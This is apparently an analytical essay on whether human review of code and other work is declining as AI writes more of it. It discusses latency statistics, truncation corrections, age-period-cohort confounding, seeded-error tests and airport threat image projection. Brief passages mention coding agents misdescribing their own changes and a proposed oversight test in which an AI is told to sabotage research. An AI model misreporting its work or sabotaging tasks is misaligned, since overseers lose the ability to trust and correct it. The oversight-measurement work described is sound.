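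Old flaws found by a better tool are evidence that checking for them had long been weak, but they are very little evidence of whether it has recently become weaker. With a hazard of 0.05 per year, about 55% of hard errors are still hidden after twelve years. If people had stopped looking for them in the last two of those years, 61% would be. A scan would then find only about a tenth more flaws of that age, an increase that an analyst could easily and wrongly attribute to a slightly better tool.

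## What would a real decline in human checking look like?

If human checking is eroding, errors of the same kind and severity should take longer to find in recent cohorts than in earlier cohorts of the same age. Reviewers should also be putting less effort into each unit of work, and more errors should come to light because a user complained or something broke.

Suppose programmers make 100 errors of one kind in a year. Reviewers catch some before release, and the rest stay hidden until a later checker or a user finds them.

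| | Before | Checking erodes | Users double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught before release | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| Yearly hazard from later checking | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Yearly hazard from users | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| One-year detection rate | 76% | 61% | 80% |
| Average latency of released errors (years) | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Share of released errors that users find | 40% | 57% | 57% |

Users find 57% of the released errors in both of the last two columns, so that share alone isn't enough to detect erosion. The one-year detection rate does differ between the two cases. It also helps rule out longer-lived code, which barely changes it, and better tools, which raise it. Harder work is more difficult to rule out. If a product becomes more intricate for reasons unrelated to AI, the rate falls and more errors reach users, even though reviewers are trying as hard as ever.

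In that case, evidence about reviewers' effort becomes important. It isn't conclusive either, since a reviewer who spends the usual hour on unfamiliar code may catch fewer errors. Still, most of the evidence available in late 2026 concerns effort, because reviews leave a record immediately, while some errors take years to appear.

### Less human attention per line

Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before they could detect any use of coding agents, with the nine months to June 2026. In the earlier period, human reviewers wrote 3.96 comments per 1,000 lines of the changes they reviewed. In the later period, they wrote 1.82 on changes with no detected AI use and 1.44 on changes with it. People still reviewed almost 80% of the changes with no detected AI use, about the same share as before,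 so a manager who tracked only whether somebody had reviewed each change would have missed the decline.

Some of the drop in comments per line comes from larger changes. The monthly counts imply that the average reviewed change with no detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per change fell by about a quarter, from 1.45 to 1.10. Comments per line therefore fell by about half. But the line counts include generated files and code copied from other projects, which reviewers can often reasonably skip. If most of the extra lines are of this kind, attention to the lines that matter fell by closer to a quarter than a half.

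The rate fell by about as much in the 332 repositories that were active throughout, so new projects don't explain the drop. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, which suggests automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but 20% in June 2026. New projects explain much of this decline, because the June 2026 share was still 44% in the repositories active throughout.

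He and colleagues saw a similar pattern inside the company whose management wanted to double output. Between early 2025 and April 2026, pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. Over the study period, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The amount of careful human review seems to have stayed about constant while output grew.

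In both studies, reviewers also paid less attention to work that people wrote themselves. He and colleagues found that pull requests labelled as AI-written were no less likely to receive a human review than others by the same author in the same month, and they drew about 9% more human comments. An analyst who compared AI-written with human-written work from the same month would therefore miss the decline, and would need to compare with earlier years instead.

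### What reverts can reveal

He and colleagues counted reverts, in which developers undo merged changes, and found that they made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. This is useful evidence about errors that cause trouble quickly. If a change breaks a service on the day it ships, undoing it is often the easiest remedy, so a sudden collapse in review quality would probably have produced more reverts.

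Reverts are a much poorer measure of slow errors. After a few months, other code depends on the faulty change, and developers are more likely to write a fix than to undo it. Growing output also lowers the share of changes that are reverts. Suppose 1% of changes contain an error that leads to a revert a year later. If output triples during that year, those reverts make up only about 0.3% of current changes. The proportion of faulty changes could triple over the same period without raising the share of reverts above 1%.

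He and colleagues also checked whether developers who made AI-labelled changes had to fix them soon afterwards. In the following week, these developers opened more bug fixes than developers who made other changes, but they also opened more new features, by nearly the same margin, so they were probably busier. The longest period the researchers checked was 14 days, and an error with a hazard of 0.25 a year has only about a 1% chance of surfacing in that time. The researchers counted only fixes by the same developer in the same repository, so they would miss a bug that a user reported and a colleague fixed. They acknowledge that their measures miss defects and incidents.

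One of their results is more worrying. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers were making 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as they would have without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They may have been creating more bugs, or fixing old ones that had not been worth the effort before. The researchers classified pull requests mostly by title, and AI tools write more uniform titles, which could account for some of the difference. They did not have the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell when the bugs had been introduced.

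### Defects in AI-written changes

Bug-fix counts from open-source projects are just as ambiguous. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), the density of bug-fix commits rose in 18 of 20 projects after they adopted the coding agent Claude Code, by a median of 9.9 percentage points. The researchers identified bug fixes by keywords, which appeared in Claude Code's commits 1.32 times as often as in human ones, so the agent may have been doing a lot of the fixing.

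*Will It Survive?* tests more directly whether AI-written code contains more hidden errors. Code can go unmodified because it works or because nobody has found its defects yet. If agents' code lasted longer only because its defects surfaced late, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the commits that eventually modify it. They made up 35.6%, compared with 32.5% for human code, a difference too small to be statistically clear. Like the rest of the study, this test covers too short a period to rule out errors that take longer to surface.

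In the first two weeks, developers modified agents' code and human code at the same rate, so a study that stopped then would have found no difference. After 90 days, they modified agents' code at about two-thirds of the rate for human code.

Reviewers do accept agents' changes that have visible problems. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, ran an automated code checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents and concluded that a merge was not a reliable sign of good code. Some of these changes may have had no human reviewer, since *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review. A missing record doesn't prove that nobody read the code, and neither finding shows whether reviewers were more careful in the past.

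### Do authors find their own bugs sooner?

People may check AI-written code less effectively because nobody knows it as well as an author would. Qu's Linux data seem to support this. Bugs fixed by the person who introduced them lasted 0.88 years on average, compared with 2.59 years for bugs fixed by somebody else. The people who introduced the bugs fixed 29.7% of them. Qu attributes the difference to authors' knowledge of their code and recommends that developers keep long-term ownership of what they write.

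If she is right, delegation could leave no author who knows the code. The 29.7% of errors that are now found faster might then take as long to find as the others, which would raise the average from 2.1 years to 2.6. But there are several other explanations for the gap.

One explanation is that authors move on to other work. Suppose familiarity makes no difference, and every bug has the same hazard of 0.48 a year, which gives the overall average of 2.1 years. If a bug surfaces immediately, its author fixes it 70% of the time, and that chance halves about every year. Under these assumptions, authors fix about 30% of all bugs, and those bugs last 0.88 years on average, while the rest last 2.59, which matches Qu's figures. The match doesn't prove the explanation, because three adjustable numbers can fit three results, but it does mean that her averages can't distinguish familiarity from turnover.

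A better test would compare code whose authors had left the project with code of the same age, in the same part of Linux, whose authors had stayed.

The data also record who fixed a bug, who may not be the person who found it. If a user reports a crash and the author repairs it, the bug counts as the author's own fix even though the user found it. The type of code may matter too. Intel's graphics driver has its own testing infrastructure and developers who have worked on it for years, so its bugs would probably surface quickly no matter who wrote them.

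Experiments provide better evidence that using AI can weaken people's knowledge of code. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. The participants were learning something new, so experienced maintainers may be affected less.

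### When AI reviewers do the catching

Less human review need not mean worse checking, because AI reviewers may be catching more than people used to. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 known bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the code was merged, and the other half had surfaced later. The researchers gave AI reviewers the changes that had introduced the bugs, without telling them that the changes contained any.

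The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, and each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. An earlier model from February 2026 identified 47.7%. Claude Opus 5 also found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. If people had caught the same bugs as before, they and the AI together would have caught 82.1%. On this evidence, the company that He and colleagues studied may have been checking its code better in 2026 than in 2024, even though people were reading less of it.

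However, the benchmark contains only bugs that somebody eventually found, so it leaves out the errors that take longest to find. It also doesn't measure false alarms, which take time to check. The AI reviewers' scores dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two private company repositories, where fewer bugs were visible from the changed lines alone. They also did worse on large changes and sometimes trusted misleading descriptions of a change. Trusting misleading descriptions could matter more when AI also writes the code, since *Who Finishes the Job?* notes that agents occasionally misdescribe their own changes.

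The 82.1% figure also depends on people reviewing as carefully as before. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects that had moved from human to AI-assisted review. Reviews involving AI agents were often faster, but no combination of people and AI consistently beat human-only review on both speed and quality. The study measured quality by warning signs, such as very large changes or heavy reliance on one reviewer, so it doesn't show how many errors reviewers missed.

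AI reviewers can also lower average latency while human checking declines. Suppose human reviewers catch 50 of every 100 errors immediately and the other 50 take two years to find, so the average latency is one year. The company then adds an AI reviewer that catches 72 immediately. If people keep reviewing as before, 18 errors get past both the AI and the human reviewers, and the average falls to 0.36 years. If people start approving changes without reading them, 28 errors get through. Even if those take three years to find because fewer people know the code, the average is 0.84 years, which is still lower than before the company added the AI.

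By the definition of erosion, human checking in the second case has collapsed, although checking overall has improved. Whether that is a problem depends on how much the company can rely on its AI reviewer. Yang and colleagues found that, in up to 8.9% of cases, a replacement model missed bugs that the previous model had caught. A company whose human reviewers still read the code has some protection against this.

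Latency figures therefore need a record of who or what found each error, such as a human reviewer, an AI reviewer, an automated test, a user or an outage. Account names can provide part of this record. He and colleagues found that bots wrote about half of all review comments, and they had to remove those comments to see what people were doing. But a person can paste in a problem that an AI tool found, and the comment will look like human work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for studies that link later defects to the origin of AI-written changes and the evidence available at review.

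The record should also include warnings that people dismissed. Suppose an AI reviewer flags an error on the first day, a developer ignores the comment, and a user reports the same error a year later. If the record contains only the user's report, every check will seem to have missed the error for a year, when only the human check failed.

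## Can existing records tell the explanations apart?

Few organisations record who found each error or which warnings people dismissed. An ordinary log gives the dates each error was introduced and reported, and a short description. Suppose such a log covers several years and shows average latency rising from 6 months to 11. An analyst can rule out some explanations from the log alone, and a few more using other facts, such as the date a tool arrived.

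### Compare cohorts at the same age

The analyst should first replace the discovery-year average with detection rates at one year, two years, three years and so on. A cohort enters each comparison only when all its errors have reached that age, so errors from 2025 can't enter the one-year comparison until the end of 2026, or the three-year comparison until the end of 2028. Because every cohort's errors have had the same time to be detected, growth in output and the age of the system no longer distort the result much.

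The true denominator for these rates is the number of errors that programmers made, but the log contains only the errors that people have found. Dividing by the errors found so far makes recent cohorts look better than they are, as it did in Qu's Linux figures. Dividing by the errors found within a longer period that every cohort has completed, such as three years, is better, but it can still miss a collapse in checking.

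The table compares an earlier cohort with two possible later ones. In one, reviewers have stopped reading half the code, and nobody finds the errors in that half. In the other, programmers made half as many errors.

| | Earlier cohort | Reviewers skip half the code | Programmers make half as many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Found in the first year | 40 | 20 | 20 |
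| Found in the next two years | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Found later or never | 40 | 70 | 20 |
| True one-year detection rate | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| First-year finds as a share of three-year finds | 67% | 67% | 67% |

After three years, the log contains the same numbers for both later cohorts. Counting errors found per thousand changes doesn't help, because the rate halves in both cases. Waiting longer helps only if the missed errors are eventually found.

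A fixed period is useful for comparing cohorts, but it gives little information about how long a typical case takes. *The Secret Life of CVEs* measured how long software projects took to deal with publicly known flaws, and kept only the 62,800 of 97,700 cases that lasted less than 365 days. The median for those cases was 34 days. If the excluded cases all lasted longer, the median for the full set would have been a little under 150 days.

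### Allow for errors that nobody has found yet

Statisticians faced a similar problem in the 1980s when they tried to estimate how long AIDS took to develop in people infected through blood transfusions. As Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola (1988) explain in *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS*, nobody knew how many people transfusions had infected. The data covered only those who had already developed AIDS, much as an error log covers only the errors already found.

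Charniga and colleagues warn against confusing this situation, right truncation, with right censoring. In a censored case, the analyst knows that something exists but not when it will end, as with a line of code that nobody has modified yet. An undiscovered error is truncated because it isn't in the log at all. Standard survival analysis methods handle censored cases, but they give misleading answers if applied unchanged to a list of errors already found.

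Joëts and Mignon fitted survival models to papers that journals had already retracted and found that time to retraction fell by 7% with each later year of publication. Truncation alone could produce a similar fall. Suppose journals retract faulty papers at a constant rate of one third a year. By the end of 2023, when the data stop, retracted papers from the end of 2010 would have an average delay of 2.8 years and those from the end of 2020 an average of 1.3 years, a fall of about 8% per publication year. The close match is partly coincidence, since the study's data go back to 1923 and its models include many other factors.

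The standard correction for truncation works backwards in time. It uses the reverse-time hazard, which is the share of the errors found by a given age that people found at exactly that age:

g(d) = P(latency = d, given latency ≤ d) = f(d) / F(d)

f(d) is the share of errors with latency d, and F(d) is the share with latency d or less. The calculation excludes errors that are still hidden, so the analyst doesn't need to know how many there are. *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times* (Kalbfleisch and Lawless, 1991) builds regression models on this quantity and applies them to AIDS incubation periods and to delays in reporting cases.

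Suppose a log runs to the end of 2025 and contains these errors:

| Year made | Found in the same year | Found one year later | Found two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 2024 | 100 | 60 | Not yet known |
| 2025 | 200 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

The 460 errors have an average latency of 0.28 years, counted in whole calendar years. The analyst corrects this average by starting with the longest latency. Only the 2023 cohort is old enough to show a latency of two years, and 20 of its 100 errors have one, so g(2) is 20%. The 2023 and 2024 cohorts are old enough to show a latency of one year. Of their 240 errors with a latency of one year or less, 90 have a latency of exactly one year, so g(1) is 37.5%.

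It follows that 80% of errors have a latency of one year or less, and that 62.5% of those surface in the year programmers make them. The corrected shares are therefore 50% in the same year, 30% one year later and 20% two years later. The average latency is 0.7 years, two and a half times the uncorrected figure.

Höhle and an der Heiden, in *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Germany, 2011*, describe this estimator, which they credit to Lawless, and a further step that estimates each cohort's eventual total. Dividing the errors found so far by the share that should have surfaced by now gives 200 errors for 2024 (160 / 0.8) and 400 for 2025 (200 / 0.5). They tested such methods on a food poisoning outbreak, estimating hospital admissions before all the reports had arrived. They could later compare their estimates with a near-complete count, which an analyst of errors may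 never get.

### What the correction can't recover

The estimate of 400 includes only errors that surface within two years. The method assumes that no latency is longer than the longest it can observe, so the estimate omits an error that would take ten years to find.

The *coxrt vignette*, a guide to a statistical package for truncated data, uses AIDS cases to illustrate the problem. The infections date from January 1983 or later and the record ends in June 1986, so no incubation period longer than 3.5 years could appear, although many were longer. How many can't be determined from the data, so the vignette repeats the analysis under different assumptions about the missing cases. If nobody in the reference age group had a longer incubation period, the hazard in the other age group was 3.2 times as high. If 55% did, it was 7.7 times as high. An analyst of errors can likewise check whether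 a conclusion holds both when few errors take longer to detect than the record covers and when many do.

The correction also assumes that new errors surface at the same pace as earlier ones, so it cannot reveal the change in pace that the analyst is looking for. Suppose checking has become half as effective, and the 200 errors found in 2025 are a quarter, rather than half, of those that will surface within two years. The true total is 800, but the correction still gives 400.

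Kalbfleisch and Lawless's regression models can relax this assumption by letting the reverse-time hazard differ between groups such as cohorts. *The analysis of delays in disease reporting* (1990) shows that analysts can fit a similar model with ordinary logistic regression software. In the example, 37.5% of the errors that surfaced within a year took exactly one year in both the 2023 and 2024 cohorts, so there is no sign of a change. If reviewers had become slower and found more of the 2024 errors in 2025, that share would have risen. But if they had missed half of the 2024 errors altogether, the log would show 50 found in 2024 and 30 in 2025 instead of 100 and 60, and the share would still be 37.5%. The method can therefore detect slower discovery only among errors that people do find.

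Epidemiologists can also reconstruct past infections from later diagnoses, a method that *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay* (2019) calls back-calculation. This works if they already know from other patients how long the disease takes to develop. For errors, there is no such reference unless someone has measured detection times separately.

A record that begins on a fixed date needs a correction at its start as well as its end. The AIDS data leave out cases from before 1982, because doctors could not yet classify them properly. *Smoothing methods to estimate the hazard rate under double truncation* (2021) finds that ignoring the missing cases at both ends makes the estimated hazard too high. The Linux tags, which began in 2013, create the same gap. To correct for both ends, the analyst works out the shortest and longest latency the record could have shown for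 each error.

*Nonparametric Inferences for the Hazard Function with Right Truncation* (Akcin, 2013) notes that the reverse-time hazard has no natural interpretation, so an analyst should convert it back into the share of errors found by each age before showing it to a manager. The analyst should also state the longest latency the record could contain.

### Separate a changed mix from slower discovery

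The analyst can next ask how much of the rise comes from a change in the kinds of error. Suppose the log, after correction, shows this:

| | Share of errors before | Share after | Latency before (months) | Latency after (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple errors | 80% | 50% | 4 | 6 |
| Complex errors | 20% | 50% | 14 | 16 |
| All errors | 100% | 100% | 6 | 11 |

If only the mix had changed, the average would have risen from 6 months to 9 (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 14). The mix accounts for 3 of the 5 extra months, and slower discovery within each kind accounts for the other 2.

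The split is this clean only because latency rose by the same amount for both kinds of error. If latency for complex errors had gone from 14 months to 20, the average would have risen by 7 months. The mix would account for 3 of those months if it were changed before the latencies, and 4.2 if it were changed after. A common solution is to average the two, which gives 3.6 months for the mix and 3.4 for slower discovery.

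The mix of errors found can change even when programmers are making the same kinds of errors as before. In the earlier example of a tool that scanned a whole system, average latency jumped although neither easy nor hard errors had a longer average than before. An analyst using the split would attribute the whole rise to the mix, and could easily conclude that programmers had started to make harder errors, when the tool had found more of the old ones.

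The mix of simple and complex errors in the log also changes as a cohort ages. Suppose programmers make equal numbers of each, and people find 80% of the simple ones and 20% of the complex ones within a year. After one year, four in five of the errors in the log are simple. That proportion falls towards one half as people find the remaining complex errors. An analyst who compared an old cohort with a recent one would wrongly conclude that complex errors had become rarer, so this comparison also needs cohorts of the same age.

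The 2 months of slower discovery could still have several causes, including weaker checking. AI agents may also have caused the 3-month mix effect by making the work more complex.

### Why the dates can't separate three trends

Even a perfect log, with every error in it, would leave a harder problem. The chance that people find an error in a given year can depend on three things: how old the error is, which year it is, and when somebody made the error. Old errors may be harder to find than new ones. Checkers may become better or worse from one calendar year to the next. And programmers may make subtler errors than they used to. But the three dates are tied together:

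discovery date = introduction date + latency

Demographers call this the age-period-cohort problem, where age is latency, period is the discovery date and cohort is the introduction date. Suppose people find these shares of the errors still hidden:

| Year made | In the same year | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40% | 36% | 32% |
| 2023 | 36% | 32% | 29% |
| 2024 | 32% | 29% | 26% |

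One explanation is that checking is getting worse, with the share of hidden errors that people find falling by a tenth each calendar year. Another is that checking is as good as ever, but errors become a tenth harder to find with each successive cohort and another tenth harder with each year of age. Both explanations reproduce every number in the table, as does a blend with half of each trend.

*Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* shows that adding any number s to the slopes for age and cohort and subtracting s from the slope for period leaves every prediction unchanged, because age − period + cohort = 0. More data of the same kind won't separate the three slopes, because the same relationship holds for every new error.

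The problem affects only steady trends. *In-person social isolation in the age of smartphones* describes how researchers now estimate the bends and jumps in each effect, then work out all the combinations of steady trends that fit the data. If a company dismissed half its reviewers in January 2025 and the chance of discovery dropped that month for errors of every age, steady trends in the other two effects could not explain the drop. A five-year decline caused by reviewers gradually reading less would be much harder to identify.

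Researchers have had a similar dispute over the decades-long rise in autism diagnoses, which could reflect more children with autism, better detection or wider diagnostic criteria. MacInnis (2021), in *Time-to-event estimation of birth prevalence trends*, recounts that one team forced a solution by adding a constraint, and a critic pointed out that the same method could as easily have supported the opposite conclusion.

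In MacInnis's model, each birth cohort contains a fixed number of children with autism, whom doctors diagnose over time. The birth year determines that number, and the calendar year determines the chance of diagnosis. The model can separate the two effects because it assumes that, in any year, doctors are equally likely to diagnose every undiagnosed child who shows symptoms, whatever the child's age. MacInnis acknowledges that doctors may diagnose severe cases sooner, and suggests analysing subgroups separately. The assumption is doubtful for errors, since the ones that survive longest tend to be the hardest to find. If the stock of hard errors grew, the model could wrongly show a decline in checking.

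### Facts from outside the log

Outside information can help tell the explanations apart, and the simplest kind is the date of a rule change. During the German outbreak, the authorities asked local offices on May 23, 2011 to report suspected cases of a severe complication directly, without the usual quality checks. Höhle and an der Heiden show how a model can change the chance of a report from that date for all cases not yet reported, regardless of when the patient went into hospital. An analyst can treat a new reporting deadline the same way. A wider definition of error needs a different adjustment, because it changes how many errors count. In MacInnis's model, new criteria change the size of older cohorts from the date of the change and the size of later cohorts from the start.

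Logs of review effort can also help tell the explanations apart. *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach* (Bijlsma, Daniel and colleagues, 2017) examines a method that replaces the calendar year with factors that changed from year to year. For errors, these might be the hours that reviewers spent per change and the tools that ran on the code. Unlike the calendar year, these factors rarely change at a constant rate, so the analyst can separate their effects from those of age and cohort.

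The method needs a measure of every factor through which the calendar year acts. Bijlsma and colleagues simulated heart disease deaths among 100,000 people, with four factors that changed over time, including smoking and statin use. When they left out a factor responsible for about 40% of the calendar effect, its influence shifted into the estimates for age and birth cohort, and the cohort estimate was the most distorted relative to its size. An analyst who recorded review hours but not improvements in scanners would wrongly conclude that newer errors had become easier to find. The results were also biased when a measured factor depended on age as well as calendar year. Review hours have this problem because reviewers may spend longer on complicated changes.

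A comparison between parts of a system that received a tool at different times needs fewer measurements. Suppose a company installs a scanner on its payment code in January 2022 and on its mobile app in January 2024. To keep the example simple, suppose it later learns of every error, so that these one-year detection rates are exact:

| Year made | Payment code | Mobile app |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 60% | 50% |
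| 2022 | 66% | 40% |
| 2024 | 56% | 46% |

Between the 2020 and 2022 cohorts, the app's rate fell by 10 points without a scanner. If the payment code's rate would otherwise have fallen as much, to 50%, the scanner added 16 points to it. The app later got a scanner too, and between the 2022 and 2024 cohorts its rate rose 6 points while the payment code's fell 10, which again implies an effect of 16 points. The scanner therefore doesn't explain the underlying decline of 10 points every two years, but weaker checking or more difficult work across the company could.

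The comparison assumes that the two parts would have changed by the same amount without the scanner. That may be wrong if the company installed the scanner first where it was having the most trouble. Reviewers may also read scanned code less carefully, or move to code that has no scanner. The 16 points would then include the effects of these reactions as well as the effect of the scanner itself.

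The parts being compared must also be able to contain errors of the same ages. Linux developers maintain several older versions of the kernel alongside the newest one. Przymus and colleagues report that the median time from introducing a vulnerability to fixing it was 1,112 days in version 6.12 and 2,677 days in version 5.4, and conclude that moving to newer versions brings a measurable security advantage. But version 5.4 came out in November 2019 and has mostly received fixes since then, so few of its flaws are recent. If developers fixed a flaw in 2025 that shipped with version 5.4, it was at least five years old. Version 6.12 came out five years later and contains newer code with newer flaws. The gap between the medians is 4.3 years, so the difference in code age could account for most of it. Comparing the dates on which developers fixed the same flaw in both versions would show more directly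 whether fixes reach older versions later.

### What each explanation predicts

After these steps, an analyst can compare the results with what each explanation predicts. The rates in the table are detection rates at fixed ages.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The system is older, or its output has stopped growing | The discovery-year average rises while the rates stay level | The rates fall in recent cohorts |
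| Code stays in use for longer | Code age and latency rise together, and the rates barely change | Latency rises much faster than code age |
| The work is more complex | Slow kinds of error become more common, and tasks were harder before work began | The rates fall just as much for simple errors in simple work |
| Reporting rules changed | The figure jumps on the date of the change, or only the time from discovery to report grows | The rise began before the change, or remains when the analyst applies the old rule to both periods |
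| Better tools are finding old errors | Many old errors surface soon after a tool arrives, mainly in the parts that have it | Latency rises as much in parts without the tool |
| Human checking is weaker | The rates fall within each kind of error, reviewers spend less effort per change, and users find more of the errors | The rates hold steady for errors that tools can't find |

Some pairs of explanations can't be told apart in existing records. A gradual decline in checking looks the same as errors gradually becoming harder to find, for the reason the age-period-cohort table illustrates. Logs of review effort can make one explanation more plausible but can't establish which is correct.

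If a company changes how it classifies errors and introduces a new tool everywhere at the same time, the two effects can't be separated in its records unless someone can reclassify the errors under the old rule. If the log doesn't record discovery dates separately from reporting dates, slower discovery looks the same as slower reporting. If it doesn't record who or what found each error, weaker human checking with a good new tool can look the same as steady human checking with a mediocre tool.

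In recent cohorts, the hardest explanations to tell apart are that fewer errors were made and that more were missed. A company whose 2026 code has produced few known errors may have better programmers, better AI agents or reviewers who have stopped looking. The company can start to tell these apart from its log only when the missed errors surface, which could take years. To find out sooner, it needs a set of errors whose number it already knows.

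## How can checking be measured directly?

The simplest way to know how many errors there are is to plant them. An organisation puts seeded errors into work before review and counts how many the reviewers catch, which gives a result within weeks. If they catch 60 out of 100 one year and 40 out of 100 the next, they have become worse at catching errors like these, whatever has happened to latency.

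### How many errors to plant

Reviewers will catch more in some periods than in others by chance, so the number of seeded errors matters. Suppose an organisation wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40%, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. It needs about 97 seeded errors in each period:

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6))² / 0.2² ≈ 97

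The 0.5 is the average of the two catch rates and the 0.2 is the size of the fall. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a smaller fall takes many more errors. For a fall from 60% to 50%, the organisation would need about 388 in each period.

If one change in 50 contains a seeded error, collecting 97 seeded errors requires 4,850 reviewed changes. A small team might need years to review that many, unless it planted errors so often that reviewers noticed. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch or miss each error independently. Ten errors in one long document provide less information than ten errors in ten documents, because a tired reviewer may miss several errors in the same document.

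The kind of errors planted in a test can change the result as much as the number. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI models and two commercial AI review tools on them. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. If the test had contained only inserted mistakes, the systems together would have caught all of them.

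Litvak did not count false alarms, but a test should, because a reviewer who flags every sentence will catch every planted error. Litvak also points out that the mix of planted errors may differ from the mix in real papers. One solution is to plant errors that people really made, as Yang and colleagues did when they tested AI reviewers on known bugs. Errors that took years to find are especially useful, since a decline in checking may affect them most. But reviewers may remember a famous bug, and an AI reviewer may have seen its fix in training.

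Most organisations can use seeded errors only to test review before release, because few would leave a known flaw in a live product, or a false result in a published paper, to see how long people took to notice. Somebody has to keep a list of the seeded errors and remove any that reviewers miss.

Chan and colleagues propose a similar test for AI research and development, in which a company would measure how often its oversight systems catch an AI system told to sabotage the work.

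### Planted bombs in airport X-rays

Airports have planted threats in this way for about two decades. Threat image projection software adds an X-ray image of a gun, bomb or knife to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a security screener reports a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. The software measures the catch rate and also helps raise it, because people tend to miss targets they rarely see.

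Planted threat images can reveal a decline in detection that real threats are too rare to show. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study of screeners at airport checkpoints. When the workload was high, screeners began to miss more planted images after ten minutes, and their detection rate fell faster as the shift went on.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. They also analysed 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted images did better in these tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the images had almost 50% higher odds of catching a real item.

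Screeners caught 79% of the real items. Their detection rate for planted images was higher and rose past 90% during the study, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the rise came from greater skill or from familiarity with the images. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, which together showed about 500 threat items, each in four images taken from different angles. Screeners saw an average of 345 planted images every six months, enough to see each item more than once a year. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year, which may have been too few to prevent familiarity.

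If familiarity explains much of the rise, screeners could have become worse at finding real threats while their scores improved. A software company that planted the same 97 bugs every quarter would have the same problem. It could avoid this by drawing each quarter's bugs at random from one large pool and never reusing one.

High scores also make a test less sensitive. Buser and colleagues calculated how many images a screener must see before the scores reliably separate good screeners from bad ones. Meeting a commonly accepted minimum standard of reliability took 93 images in the first half-year and 189 in the last, when most screeners were catching nearly everything. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images if the average approaches 90%.

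Some planted images are easy to spot because they look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners rated 600 planted images and judged 34% to contain a visual fault or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats the software placed among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats it placed in a bag. Seeded bugs could also be easy to spot if, for example, their style differs from that of the surrounding code.

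Covert tests are more realistic, and their results can be much worse. According to Good Morning America, ABC News reported that undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security got weapons or explosives past airport screening 95% of the time. These results are not comparable with the European ones because the tests may have been harder, and they covered the whole checkpoint, including searches of people.

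Even a long-running testing programme can produce poor records. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, found in 2016 that some airports had not reported their screeners' test results as the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) required. The TSA judged the pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes unreliable. If the airports with the worst results are the least likely to report them, the national average will look better than it should. GAO notes that the TSA issued new procedures for collecting the data in October 2016.

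### Auditing a random sample

An independent audit measures how well reviewers catch real errors, rather than seeded ones that somebody thought to plant. The organisation draws a random sample of reviewed work, perhaps the same sample it would need for the retrospective that Chan and colleagues propose, and an auditor checks it without knowing what the reviewers found. The auditor needs to see the version the reviewers saw, because the corrected version no longer contains the errors they caught.

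Suppose the reviewers found 60 errors in the sample, the auditor found 50, and 30 of the errors are the same. The auditor's 50 errors can serve as a test of the reviewers, who caught 30 of them, or 60%. If they also caught 60% of all the errors, the 60 they found imply a total of 100:

estimated errors = (found by reviewers × found by auditor) / found by both = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

The reviewers and the auditor found 80 different errors between them, so about 20 remain.

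In the next period, the reviewers find 40 errors and the auditor again finds 50, with 20 found by both. The estimated total is still 100, but the reviewers' catch rate has dropped to 40%. Average latency may have risen, or it may have fallen, for example because output was growing.

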